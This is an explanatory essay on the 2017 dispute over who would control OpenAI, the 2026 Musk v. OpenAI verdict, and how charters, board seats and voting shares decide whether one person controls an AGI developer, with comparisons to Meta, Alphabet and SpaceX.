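# Should one person control the first AGI? The case for distributed control and the staged compromises proposed at OpenAI

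## The 2017 dispute over control of OpenAI

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and several others founded OpenAI, an American artificial intelligence (AI) developer, as a nonprofit in December 2015. In August and September 2017, Altman, Musk, Brockman and Sutskever tried to agree on a for-profit company that would carry on its work. They failed, largely because they could not agree on how much control Musk should have and for how long. Altman wrote that no one person should control the world's first artificial general intelligence (AGI). Musk wanted control of the new company at the start and said this would soon change. Altman seems to have been open to a compromise in which one person would have control until some milestone and then lose it. Any AI company with a dominant founder faces the same question, and OpenAI's founders left an unusually full written record of their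 arguments.

AGI loosely means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, but founders and contracts use other definitions. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of the founders' correspondence, includes a draft charter that Altman sent to Musk in April 2018. The draft defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically-valuable creative work". A system that answered any question well but could not work unsupervised would arguably be AGI under the first definition but not the second. The difference matters a good deal if someone has promised to hand over power once AGI arrives.

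Control is the power to settle a developer's decisions against the wishes of everyone else involved. Under sole control, one person has that power, whether through votes, board seats, office or command of the technology. Under distributed control, no single person can settle the decisions that matter. Distributed control refers to how power is divided within one developer, not to how many developers have AGI. If ten companies each had AGI and each obeyed its founder, none would have distributed control. Staged control starts with one person and passes to others at a set point.

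The founders had in mind a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose that directors must weigh alongside shareholders' interests. In their emails they call it a "B-corp". Choosing that form left open who would control the company, which is what they ended up fighting about.

### The founding aims

Altman opened the correspondence on 25 May 2015, when he ran Y Combinator, a firm that funds start-ups. He asked Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI". Altman had concluded that nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, and he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Google owned DeepMind, Demis Hassabis's London laboratory, which OpenAI's founders regarded as the leader in the field.

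A month later Altman sent a plan for governing the project. Five people would be in charge: Musk, Altman, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world, and the five would decide what that required when it was not obvious. The head of the research team would probably not be one of the five, and the researchers' financial reward would not depend on what they built. Musk answered "Agree on all". The plan distributed control only in a limited sense, because Altman had picked the five and his email has no rule for replacing them.

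By November the plan had shrunk to a nonprofit board of Altman, Musk and Sutskever, a leading researcher they were recruiting from Google. Two outsiders would be added later by majority vote. The bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. Musk doubted the structure because he thought an ordinary company with a nonprofit beside it would probably work better, not because it gave him too little power. He also pressed the others to announce a funding commitment of $1 billion, arguing that anything close to $100 million would look hopeless next to Google or Facebook, and he offered to cover whatever other donors did not provide.

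In public, the founders talked about spreading power. In a draft of the launch statement that Musk circulated on 8 December 2015, OpenAI was to ensure that the power of digital intelligence was "not overly concentrated", and Altman kept the idea in his rewrite. In February 2016 Musk told Brockman, who was running the new laboratory day to day, that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won. In April, when a journalist asked about his fears, Musk wrote to his aide Sam Teller that the wise course was to make sure AI's power was widely distributed and "not controlled by any one company or person". He added that this was why they had created OpenAI.

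That sentence and the events of 2017 only partly support calling Musk a hypocrite. In 2015 and 2016, the founders mostly envisioned many people using AI of similar strength so that, as Brockman put it in March 2016, the many could keep any one bad actor in check. They wrote much less about who would have the final say inside OpenAI. Musk could also object to one person controlling a finished AGI and want to run the young company that hoped to build it, but the two positions would conflict if the company succeeded while he was still running it.

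### Computing power and the case for a company

A shortage of computing power in 2017 reopened the question of OpenAI's structure. Its researchers were training a program to play Dota 2, a competitive online video game. In an update on 12 June, Sutskever reported that every experiment used more than 1,000 processor cores, although the program played only a simplified version with one player on each side. He wrote that the laboratory needed ten times as many GPUs (graphics processors, the chips that train neural networks) within a month or two to have even a theoretical chance at its projects. Musk replied that they should find the least expensive way to make sure computing power was not a constraint.

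Sutskever made the general argument a month later. He believed that researchers would find the right algorithms once they had enough hardware to run large experiments in seven to ten days. He estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's research groups, had around 100,000 GPUs. OpenAI had 600 and wanted 5,000 as soon as possible. The expansion would cost at most $12 million for equipment and another $5–6 million to run over the next year, which donors could perhaps have paid. But he expected hardware costs to grow exponentially, and he estimated that the hardware for AGI itself would cost something under $10 billion, a ceiling more than 500 times what he was asking for that year.

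Donors do not usually give that much, but investors sometimes do in return for a share of the profits. On 13 July Brockman and Musk met to discuss a merger with Cerebras, a start-up that designs AI chips, and they also discussed OpenAI's own structure. Brockman reported afterwards that Musk thought a nonprofit had definitely been right early on but might not be right any longer, and said that he and Sutskever agreed. On 21 July, after Musk forwarded a newspaper article about China's plans for AI, Brockman outlined three steps: a research nonprofit until the end of 2017, a for-profit company for research and hardware from 2018, and a government project at some unknown date.

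On 11 August OpenAI's program beat the world's best players at one-against-one Dota. That evening Musk wrote to the others that it was time for OpenAI's next step and that "this is the triggering event", meaning the event that would start the new company. They had not yet agreed on what would end anyone's control of that company.

### From the Dota match to 20 September

The talks lasted about six weeks. Shivon Zilis, the liaison between Musk and OpenAI, sent Musk a memo just after midnight on 28 August listing Brockman and Sutskever's remaining questions, including how long Musk's control would last and how it would pass to others. Musk replied seven minutes later that this was very annoying and that she should encourage the two to go and start a company. He wrote that he had had enough, but the negotiation continued.

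A week later, Zilis and Brockman were exchanging messages about shares and board seats. One of them wrote that Musk had sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about owning between 50 and 60 per cent. OpenAI's (2024) timeline of the dispute, published with many of the emails, attributes the message to Zilis, while *OpenAI Email Archives* attributes it to Brockman. The discrepancy matters little, since both were in touch with Musk and neither objected to the description.

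On a call that month, Musk talked about moving from the nonprofit to something "essentially philanthropic" that might be a B-corp or an ordinary company. OpenAI published notes from the call in *The truth Elon left out* (2026), and everyone in them sounds cheerful. Musk told the others he had never heard of a B-corp until Altman brought it up. He liked Sutskever's idea of a new entity bound to the mission, wanted the nonprofit to survive in some form, and said he would work out the details.

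On 13 September Musk set out terms for the board, writing that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company" but that "this will change quickly" as the board grew. Two days later, before the founders had agreed who would run the company, a public benefit corporation called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc. was registered. Musk had told Jared Birchall, his wealth manager, to create it. The name follows the pattern of SpaceX's full name, Space Exploration Technologies Corporation.

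They never agreed. On the afternoon of 20 September, Sutskever emailed Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Brockman, with the subject line "Honest Thoughts". He and Brockman warned Musk that the planned structure gave him a path to sole control of AGI, and said they doubted he would give up that control when the time came.

They also wrote in the email that they had not been able to fully trust Altman's judgement during the talks because they did not understand what he was after. They said his reasons for wanting the title of chief executive had changed, and they asked whether AGI was truly his primary motivation and how it connected to his political goals. They credited him with standing his ground on long-term control when they had been ready to ignore the issue, and admitted that the prospect of money in two or three years had influenced their own conduct. They asked all four to meet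 that day.

Musk replied nine minutes later that discussions were over and that he would stop funding OpenAI until the two made a firm commitment to stay. Otherwise, he wrote, he was "just being a fool" who provided free money for their start-up. He soon added that he was also withdrawing his earlier offer. Altman wrote that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. That message is time-stamped the following morning in the court exhibit reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. OpenAI's post puts it in the same minute as Musk's first reply, which is probably a copying mistake.

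### Tesla and Musk's departure

Two days later Zilis told Musk that Brockman and Sutskever wanted to continue with the nonprofit and knew they would have to guarantee that they would not leave to do something else. She wrote that Altman had lost a lot of trust in both men, found their messaging childish at times, and planned to step away for ten days to think about how much he wanted to work with them. Brockman and Sutskever believed that a determined effort could bring in hundreds of millions of dollars in donations, but Altman was sure only of tens of millions.

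OpenAI's later account is the main source for what Musk wanted in return for staying. According to that account, in early October he asked for two more seats on the nonprofit's board, a promise from Brockman and Sutskever not to quit for some time, and a commitment not to recruit staff away. They considered these terms but did not accept them. A few weeks later, Musk called it a happy accident that the for-profit company had not been formed, because it could never have raised enough money, and he began to argue that OpenAI should merge into Tesla.

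A merger with Tesla would have dealt with both funding and control. Tesla could pay for computing on a scale that a nonprofit could not, and Musk was its chief executive, so OpenAI would have come under his management without further negotiation over a board. In a journal entry of 6 November, Brockman wrote that he and Sutskever would have preferred the B-corp, but that they preferred the nonprofit to Tesla. His list of options put a B-corp with an "appropriate control structure" first, a well-funded nonprofit second, and leaving to do something of their own third.

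In January 2018 the founders considered raising $10 billion through an initial coin offering, the sale of a new digital currency to the public. OpenAI says that Musk agreed to it in the middle of the month. By 31 January he had turned against it because he thought OpenAI would lose its credibility, and he wrote to the others that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". He thought the only solutions were a major expansion of OpenAI, of Tesla's AI work, or perhaps of both. That night Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI to join Tesla, suggested that OpenAI attach itself to Tesla "as its cash cow", with revenue from self-driving cars paying for the research. Musk forwarded the email within hours and said that only Tesla had any chance of competing with Google, though he thought the chance was small.

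According to OpenAI, its staff did not want to work at Tesla, and Musk left. At a farewell meeting on 20 February 2018, he told the team to pursue the path they saw to raising billions of dollars a year and said he would build advanced AI at Tesla. Ten months later, he said that without a dramatic change in execution and resources, OpenAI had a 0% chance of being relevant compared with DeepMind and Google.

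### Two accounts of the break

OpenAI says that everyone, including Musk, agreed in 2017 that a for-profit company was the next step, and that the talks failed because he demanded majority equity, the post of chief executive and full control. According to OpenAI, Musk also said that he needed to accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars, that he had suffered in the past from not having full control, and, in a discussion of succession, that his children might control AGI.

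Musk says that he asked for control of a new company for a limited time, and that his co-founders then took a charity he had paid for and used it to make themselves rich. He told the court in 2026 that he had been a fool who gave them free funding to create a start-up. He had written almost the same thing to them on 20 September 2017, so he did not invent the complaint for the lawsuit.

Each version leaves things out, though neither is false. Musk's demand for a majority stake appears in a message from the time. His demand to be chief executive is recorded less directly, in "Honest Thoughts", where Brockman and Sutskever reminded him of it. He did not dispute it in his replies. The phrase "absolute control" comes from the people negotiating with Musk, while he himself wrote "initial control". The stories about Mars and his children are supported only by the word of his opponents in a lawsuit.

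OpenAI chose the emails in its 2024 timeline to win an argument. It left out the August memo, in which Brockman and Sutskever appear willing to give Musk nearly full control for a time. It printed "Honest Thoughts" in full, but its commentary quotes only from the part addressed to Musk and skips the questions about Altman, who was by then the company's chief executive. Its heading for September 2017, "We rejected Elon's terms", oversimplifies what happened. Brockman and Sutskever raised objections and asked for a meeting, and Musk ended the talks and withdrew the offer.

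Musk's lawyers also quoted selectively. In a court filing, they quoted him as insisting that OpenAI remain essentially philanthropic, but they cut the same sentence's mention of a B-corp or an ordinary company. It is hard for Musk to claim that a for-profit arm was in itself a betrayal, because he suggested an ordinary company alongside the nonprofit in November 2015 and arranged for a for-profit company to be registered in 2017.

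Brockman's journal gives Musk stronger support. On 6 November 2017 Brockman wrote that "the true answer is that we want him out", that it would be wrong to "steal the non-profit from him" by converting it without him, and that Musk could correctly say they had not been honest with him about still wanting a for-profit company. OpenAI replies that these were the worries of two people deciding whether to accept Musk's conditions, that they declined because accepting would have been a lie, and that no one ever told him otherwise. That reading fits the surrounding lines, but OpenAI has an interest in promoting it because the quoted lines embarrass the company.

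### The lawsuit and the verdict

OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit in March 2019. Musk asked only that OpenAI make clear he had no financial interest in the subsidiary. In October 2022, after learning that investors valued OpenAI at $20 billion, he wrote to Altman that this was "a bait and switch". He founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023, and sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024.

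Musk had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years. *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reported that he asked the court to make the company pay more than $130 billion to its nonprofit arm, remove Altman and Brockman from its leadership and undo its restructuring. He also accused Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, of aiding the breach. OpenAI's lawyers replied that his donations had come with no commitment that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit, that he had himself pushed for a for-profit company, and that he had left when he failed to get control of it.

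The trial in Oakland, California, lasted three weeks in the spring of 2026. On 18 May, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. Musk had argued that he did not understand the full extent of OpenAI's change until 2023. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it at once and dismissed the claims, saying that a substantial amount of evidence supported the jury's finding.

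The verdict did not decide who was right about control. The jurors first had to decide whether the claims were filed too late, and Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese legal commentary, explains that the verdict form told them to skip the remaining questions if so. They therefore never considered whether OpenAI had broken a charitable trust. That question concerned what Altman and Brockman owed to a donor and a charity. The claims did not cover whether Musk should have controlled the company in 2017 or whether anyone should control the first AGI alone, though both questions were background to the case. CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* quotes Musk's complaint on X that he had lost on "a calendar technicality". He was right that the jury did not decide the merits, but a time limit is an ordinary reason to lose a case.

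Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. A party can normally appeal only when the whole case is over, and the judge had held back his antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims for a second phase. On 19 May he therefore asked for a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost. Mondaq reported that by about 10 August the judge had not ruled on this request and Musk had not filed a notice of appeal. Meanwhile, she had appointed a mediator for the entire dispute. Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (26 November 2026) reports nothing about the appeal beyond Musk's statement that he would file one.

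Two other cases are easy to confuse with this one. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) describes xAI's appeal in a suit over trade secrets. Musk's companies are also suing OpenAI in Texas under antitrust law over ChatGPT's place on Apple's phones, and a jury will hear that case from 15 March 2027.

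## How to tell whether one person is in control

A useful test of whether one person is in control is to take a few decisions that people might fight over, such as releasing a model, dismissing the chief executive, selling the company or changing its rules. The test is whether that person could push each decision through if everyone else opposed it, and whether they could stop it if everyone else favoured it. This is more useful than relying on the labels people choose. Musk called what he was asking for "initial control", while his co-founders called it "absolute control".

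Only the first power amounts to control. The second is a veto, which many people hold in companies they don't control. A veto over changes to the rules is more serious, though, because someone who starts out in control can use it to stay in control for as long as they like.

### Seven things to check

A company's charter, bylaws, agreements with investors and, to some extent, computer systems show whether one person is in control. The order below matters because a later item can cancel an earlier one.

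1. Who gets the profits? People tend to quote this figure first, but it is the poorest guide to control, because companies can issue shares that earn dividends and carry no votes. SpaceX's *S-1/A#2* (2026), an amended prospectus for its stock-market listing, provides for up to 10 billion shares of this kind.

2. Who has the votes? Founders often hold stock with ten votes a share, so one has to count votes and not shares. The count should include stock that the person can vote without fully owning it, such as shares in a family trust or shares they have yet to earn. More than half of the votes will carry most decisions, some need two-thirds, and exactly half can block a proposal but not pass one.

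3. Who appoints and removes the directors? A charter can reserve seats for the holders of one class of shares, and an overall majority then has no say over those seats. Removal matters as much as appointment. A director whom one person can dismiss tomorrow is unlikely to vote against that person today.

4. Who can make the board bigger? Four seats out of seven is a majority and four out of nine is not, so whoever can add seats can make or break a majority.

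5. Who can amend the charter? Every right above lasts only until someone with the power to delete it does so. The thing to look for is whether a group has to consent before it loses its own rights.

6. What can the chief executive do without asking? Boards usually meet a few times a year and vote mostly on what managers bring to them. A drafter should list the decisions that need the board's approval and name who can dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI's founders had one such item in mind in 2015, when they planned to require the board's consent before anyone released dangerous technology.

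7. Who has the model, the computers and the money? A trained model consists of its weights, a very large set of numbers, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run it. Someone with sole access to the weights and the machines could ignore a board, at least for a while. Someone who can withdraw the money may not need a seat on the board at all.

### The board in Musk's email of 13 September 2017

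Musk wrote his email to Sutskever and Brockman at 12:40 a.m. and said he was "super tired", so it can't be read as a legal draft, but it is the most detailed statement of his terms that OpenAI has published.

Investors in the first funding round would hold preferred stock, a separate class from the common stock held by founders and employees. Musk would own most of the preferred stock. Preferred shareholders would appoint four directors, and common shareholders would elect three, initially Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. Each new lead investor or ally would probably bring one more director, and some independent directors would also join. Musk was aiming for 12 directors, or more like 16 if the board really ended up "deciding the fate of the world". Adding or removing a director would require the agreement of all but one of the existing directors.

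| Directors | Musk's appointees | Musk's share | What his four could do in an ordinary vote | Votes needed to add another director |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | 57% | Pass or block anything | 6 |
| 8 | 4 | 50% | Block, but not pass | 7 |
| 9 | 4 | 44% | Neither, without an ally | 8 |
| 12 | 4 | 33% | Neither, without allies | 11 |
| 16 | 4 | 25% | Neither, without allies | 15 |

Musk would have lost control quickly if the board had grown. With one new director, votes could have tied, and because a tied motion fails, he could have blocked decisions but not forced them through. With a second new director, the others could have outvoted him.

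But six of the seven original directors would have had to approve the eighth, so any two could have refused, and Musk would have appointed four. He could have kept the board at seven, and himself in control, for as long as he wanted without breaking any rule he had proposed. The other founders could also have refused a candidate, such as an investor they regarded as Musk's ally, but their veto would have been less useful than his. If the two sides could not agree on an eighth director, Musk would still have had four of the seven votes.

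Musk's influence would also have extended beyond his own appointees. To form a majority, he would have needed three of the five later arrivals on a board of 12, or five of the nine on a board of 16. His directors and the other founders could each have vetoed any of these people before they joined. The veto gave the other founders some protection against a board full of Musk's friends, provided they were willing to leave him in control while they waited for a candidate they accepted.

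The same threshold for removals would have protected almost every director. If the director under threat could vote, that director and one ally could block a removal on a board of any size. Musk's four directors could not have removed Brockman, and the rest of the board could not have removed Musk. The board might also have lacked the legal power to remove directors. Most American start-ups that seek outside investment incorporate in Delaware, where that power ordinarily belongs to shareholders, so the founders would probably have needed a separate agreement on how to vote their shares.

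In Musk's favour, a board of 16 on these terms would really have distributed control. He put 25% in writing as his "min comfort level", and he accepted that the founders should probably lose, by nine votes to seven, if everyone they had invited was truly against them. He also expected the exact vote count hardly ever to matter, because in his experice one vote almost never decides the outcome on a good board. One vote did decide the outcome on OpenAI's own board in November 2023, when four of its six directors, the smallest possible majority, dismissed Altman.

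Musk's email left open several questions that a charter would have had to settle. He gave no date by which the board had to reach nine, 12 or 16 members. He did not expect to fill his four seats at once, and if he had sat alone at first, the other founders would have outvoted him three to one until he named more directors. His "initial control" would then have depended on his right to fill the seats whenever he chose, on his shares, or on his being chief executive, and he did not say which. He also did not say whether his right to four seats would end if he sold his shares, left or died.

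The largest gap concerns the three board seats elected by common stockholders. Musk told Sutskever that these seats would "de facto be yours" unless the founders lost the faith of a huge percentage of common stockholders. That would be true only if Musk did not own most of the common stock himself. Preferred stock can usually be converted into common stock, and if his could, he might eventually have elected all seven directors.

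### What a majority of the shares would have added

Nine days earlier, Zilis and Brockman had understood Musk to be asking for three seats or a quarter of the board, whichever was larger, with all power resting with the board. On a board of seven, he would have three seats, or 43%. He would have a majority only if there were five directors or fewer. His share would fall to 25% at 12 directors and stay at about a quarter on larger boards.

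The later email was better for Musk at the start, because a fourth seat turned his minority on a seven-member board into a majority. It would have been slightly worse for him if the board had grown past 16 members, because four fixed seats would have been less than a quarter of the total, although he would presumably have objected at that point.

In the same exchange, either Zilis or Brockman asked what power a percentage of the shares would have if the board decided everything. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* attributes the question to Zilis, while OpenAI's attribution implies it was Brockman's. The other barely answered the question, replying that the board would soon grow to at least seven members and that Musk seemed unwilling to move on his 50–60% of the equity.

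Under Delaware law, directors manage the company, and shareholders do not vote on hiring or on releasing a model. But shareholders elect the directors, normally every year, and holders of a majority of the votes can normally remove any director without giving a reason and rewrite the bylaws, which usually set the size of the board. In an ordinary company, someone with 55% of the votes can therefore choose every director, and so effectively holds whatever power the board has.

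Musk's plan departed from the ordinary rules by reserving board seats for different classes of shares. When a charter gives one class the right to elect a director, only that class can remove the director without cause. So even with an overall majority, Musk could not have removed Brockman from a common seat this way unless he also held most of the common stock.

Musk's majority of the votes would still have given him a veto over changes to the charter. In Delaware, the board must propose an amendment, and then holders of a majority of all the votes must approve it, along with a majority of any class whose rights it would harm. Musk could therefore have blocked any amendment meant to reduce his power, even after his directors had become a small minority, though he could not have passed one of his own without the board. Mergers and the sale of substantially all the company's assets also need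 approval from both the board and the shareholders, so nobody could have sold the company against his wishes.

In 2017, a Delaware public benefit corporation needed two-thirds of its votes to change or drop its public purpose, so a holder of 60% could not have done this alone. Delaware lowered the requirement to a simple majority in 2020.

The message about equity also included a question about when, if ever, the company would change to a "traditional board", presumably one that all the shareholders elect together. If Musk still had 50–60% of the votes at that point, he would have gone from choosing a quarter of the directors to choosing all of them. A founder can give up every special right on schedule and still keep control through ordinary shareholder votes, so anyone drafting a staged arrangement should work out who would win an election under the final rules.

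Musk's majority might not have lasted, because issuing new shares reduces the percentage held by anyone who doesn't buy them. A 60% stake falls to half once new investors own a sixth of the company, and a 55% stake does once they own an eleventh. OpenAI expected to need billions of dollars, so a 60% stake could have fallen below half after a round or two of investment unless Musk bought a large part of each round. But a board normally decides when to issue shares and to whom, within limits in the charter, and Musk would have begun with a majority on the board.

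Altman says Musk's first figure was much higher. Altman testified on 12 May 2026, according to CTV News, that "an early number" was 90% of the equity to start, and that it later softened but "always was a majority". *OpenAI boss Sam Altman says Musk wanted control of company* (Hairsine, 2026) reports the same figure and adds that Altman remained extremely uncomfortable with giving up a majority as the demand came down. If Musk had held 90%, new investors would have had to own four-ninths of the company before his share fell to half, and he would have had more than enough votes to change its public purpose.

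The 90% figure depends mainly on the word of Altman, a defendant with an interest in making Musk look grasping. The September messages support only 50–60%. A 90% stake would also have been hard to reconcile with what Brockman and Sutskever wanted. Zilis's memo of 28 August suggested that they would be satisfied with stakes somewhat larger than a tenth of Musk's. If each got just a tenth of Musk's stake, 90% for Musk and 9% for each of them would total 108%, leaving nothing for Altman or for the employees, whose share Brockman and Sutskever thought too small.

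According to Quartz, Altman also testified that Musk offered only a vague promise that his stake would shrink over time. CTV News quotes him as saying that Musk would not commit in writing to a contract that denied him long-term control. This is a little unfair to Musk, who did put a 25% share of the board in writing, though only in an email about seats that set no deadline and did not cover his shares. An informal promise to accept dilution does not count on the checklist, because it does not change what anyone has the power to do.

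### Office, computing power and money in 2017

In "Honest Thoughts", Brockman and Sutskever reminded Musk that he had told them he hated the job of chief executive but wanted it because everyone needed to know he was in charge. Once he had the title, he could also have kept it if his appointees stood by him, because a motion to dismiss him would have tied four to four on the eight-member board.

It is less clear how much of the company he would have run in practice. In August, Brockman and Sutskever had asked how many hours he could spare. They were content for him to have more of both time and control, or less of both, but not more control with less time, because they feared that he would make decisions without knowing enough. Zilis thought that five to ten hours a week in return for nearly full control would satisfy them. A chief executive who is present for one day a week can overrule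 his managers only on what he notices, and he will miss most of what they do.

OpenAI's board might not have controlled the company's computing power. Brockman and Sutskever expected that if the founders bought Cerebras, the AI chip company, they would do it through Tesla. They objected that Tesla had a duty to maximise its shareholders' returns, which was not OpenAI's mission. The purchase would also have left the chips with a company that Musk ran. Even if OpenAI's board had grown to 16 and outvoted him on everything, he would still have had a large say in whether OpenAI received its hardware.

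Musk had similar power over money. Zilis's memo suggested raising between $200 million and $1 billion initially, since the data centre alone might cost $100 million, and Musk planned to provide most of the first round. He stopped funding the nonprofit by email on 20 September, without needing anyone's vote.

Musk answered such worries by saying that his co-founders could always leave, and that this was their greatest power. He had a point in 2017, when OpenAI had about 55 people and little else of value. Brockman and Sutskever replied that once the company was on track to AGI, it would matter more than any individual. They were probably right. A threat to resign is serious when a company's most valuable asset is its researchers' knowledge. The threat is weaker once the company has trained a model and owns the computers to run it, because researchers who quit would leave the most valuable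 assets behind.

### Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX in 2026

SpaceX acquired Musk's AI company, xAI, with effect from 2 February 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Whoever controls SpaceX therefore controls xAI. SpaceX has since sold shares to the public in an offering priced in June, according to a company announcement (SpaceX, 2026). Meta and Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, are the natural comparisons because both develop advanced AI and gave their founders extra votes.

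| Company | Founders' votes | Who elects the directors | Who can remove a founder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, about 61% | All voting shareholders together elect all 12 | A majority of all votes can remove him as a director; the board can dismiss him as chief executive |
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, about 53% between them | All voting shareholders together elect all 10 | A majority of all votes can remove either as a director; neither is chief executive |
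| SpaceX (including xAI) | Elon Musk, 84.4% | Class B holders elect 5 of 9; all voting shareholders together elect the other 4 | Only a majority of Class B votes, of which Musk has 93.6% |

The table uses Delaware's general removal rules for Meta and Alphabet because both went public as Delaware corporations. At all three companies, each Class B share has ten votes and each Class A share has one.

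Meta (2026) reported that 342 million Class B shares were represented at its annual meeting on 27 May. Those shares carry about 61% of all the votes in the company, and Zuckerberg holds nearly the whole class. *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, a shareholder proposal on the website of PRI, a network of responsible investors, also puts his share of the votes at more than 61%. The proposal is for Meta to phase out the extra votes attached to Class B shares, ideally within seven years. Boardroom Alpha's *Meta Platforms Inc* (2026) lists a proposal to end the two-class structure and the election of 12 directors as items for the May meeting. Zuckerberg had enough votes to defeat that proposal and elect all 12 directors by himself, although he owns only about 13% of the shares.

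In its notice of the June 2026 meeting, Alphabet (2026) asked Class A and Class B shareholders to elect ten directors, including the founders, Page and Brin, and the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The two founders together hold about 6% of the shares and can outvote everyone else if they agree, but neither can do so alone. Alphabet therefore meets the definition of distributed control, but only barely, because the deciding group has just two people.

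Musk's 84.4% of the vote at SpaceX includes options he has not yet exercised, which add one or two percentage points. It also includes 1.3 billion restricted shares, which add about 19 points. He can already vote these shares but will fully own them only if he meets performance targets and other conditions.

SpaceX's board has nine seats, according to RTÉ's *Musk and insiders to retain voting control of SpaceX after IPO*. The company's charter lets Class B holders elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, which makes five. Musk's majority of the overall vote lets him choose the other four as well. Enlarging the board would not help his opponents, because Class B holders would elect 51% of the larger board too. Amending the charter would not help them either, because any change to Class B rights needs the approval of Class B holders.

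The charter also protects Musk's jobs directly. Only a majority of the Class B votes can remove him as a director, chairman or chief executive. Wang and Binnie (2026), in *Only Elon Musk can fire Elon Musk from SpaceX, filing shows*, quote Lucian Bebchuk, a professor at Harvard Law School, who called the provision uncommon. Boards usually decide whether to dismiss a chief executive, he said, and controlling shareholders rely on their power to replace the board. SpaceX's directors cannot dismiss Musk on their own, whereas Meta's could dismiss Zuckerberg, who would then have to vote them out to get his job back.

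The difference is clearer in how much stock each founder could sell before losing a majority of the board. At all three companies, a Class B share generally turns into a one-vote share when its holder sells it. On the 2026 figures, Page and Brin would lose their joint majority after selling about 9% of their holding, and Zuckerberg would lose his after selling about a third. Musk could sell more than 90% of his Class B shares and still elect five of the nine directors and block his own removal, because he needs only to own most of the remaining Class B stock, and other people own just 6% of the class today. If he sold his Class A shares too, he would own roughly 3% of the company. The Class B right to elect 51% of the directors lasts as long as any Class B share is outstanding.

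SpaceX's charter lets Musk pass on his extra votes and lets his heirs inherit his control. Class B shares keep their extra votes when transferred to relatives or certain family trusts, and SpaceX can issue new ones only to Musk, his family and some related entities. In 2017 his OpenAI co-founders asked what would happen to his control if he died and got no firm answer.

The Council of Institutional Investors complained in a letter of 9 June that buyers of SpaceX's Class A stock would have little or no voice even as their economic stake grew (CII 2026). They will also find it hard to sue. Mint's *How SpaceX's IPO cements Elon Musk's grip on the company* reports that SpaceX uses a Texas law to bar suits by shareholders who together hold less than 3% of the stock, and requires arbitration in place of class actions. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that investors expected, 3% would cost $45 billion.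 At Tesla, a shareholder with nine shares once sued over Musk's pay and won, although Musk got the pay back on appeal.

Tesla gives every share one vote. According to Mint, Musk said on an earnings call in July 2025 that he wanted enough control to steer the company well, but that others should still be able to remove him "if I go crazy". SpaceX's charter does not meet that standard, because Musk himself would decide whether he was removed.

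## The risk that one person would abuse control

A week after Musk set out his terms for the board, Sutskever and Brockman told him that they had been careless about what control of the company would mean for the world. They wrote in "Honest Thoughts" that they had not thought seriously about succeeding because it seemed hubristic. They likened themselves to AI experts who wave away safety because they don't really believe they will ever build AGI. Their case against Musk's terms, in the email that OpenAI later published, comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

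1. The proposed structure gives Musk a path to absolute control over AGI.
2. Musk says he does not want to control the final AGI, but he has shown in the negotiation that absolute control matters a great deal to him, and his conduct is the better guide to what he will do.
3. The other founders cannot count on their power to leave, because a company on track to AGI will matter much more than any individual.
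4. The founders can create another structure that avoids the danger.
5. They should therefore refuse this one.

Their argument depends on an unstated premise, that the danger of one person having control outweighed the benefit of working with Musk. In the same email, they told him that their chance of success was greatest if they joined forces with him, so refusing his terms put that benefit at risk. They evidently accepted the premise, since they offered to give up equity and personal control to keep working with him but would not accept this structure.

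Musk's terms gave him a path to lasting control of the company, because he could have kept his majority by refusing to let the board grow. Sutskever and Brockman went further and warned that he could become a dictator. A chief executive with a loyal board can probably decide how his company trains a model and who may use it, but it is much less clear that he could then ignore courts, police and armies. Sutskever and Brockman did not explain how he would do so, and researchers have since tried to explain it.

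### What Musk's conduct showed

Sutskever and Brockman's main evidence about Musk was that he wanted to be chief executive even though he hated the job. Brockman told the court in 2026 that Musk at first seemed open to Altman taking the post but eventually insisted on having it himself (ABC News, *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial*, 2026).

This is decent evidence that Musk wanted to run the company in 2017, but weaker evidence that he would have kept control of AGI. Many founders want control of a young company because they think it will fail without quick decisions. Musk was also OpenAI's largest backer and thought his equity should reflect that, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). A founder with either motive could have insisted on control and handed it over later.

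Suppose, purely for illustration, that 20 of every 100 founders would try to keep control of AGI. Suppose also that all 20 would insist on controlling the start-up, as would 40 of the other 80. Of the 60 founders who insist, 20 would try to keep control of AGI, so a founder's insistence raises the probability that he would do so from 20% to 33%. That increase is a reason for caution, but it falls well short of proving that he would keep control.

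A refusal to let control expire would be stronger evidence, because someone who means to keep control gives up much more by signing a contract that ends it than someone who wants control only for the early years. If 18 of the 20 and 12 of the 40 would refuse to sign, the chance rises to 60%.

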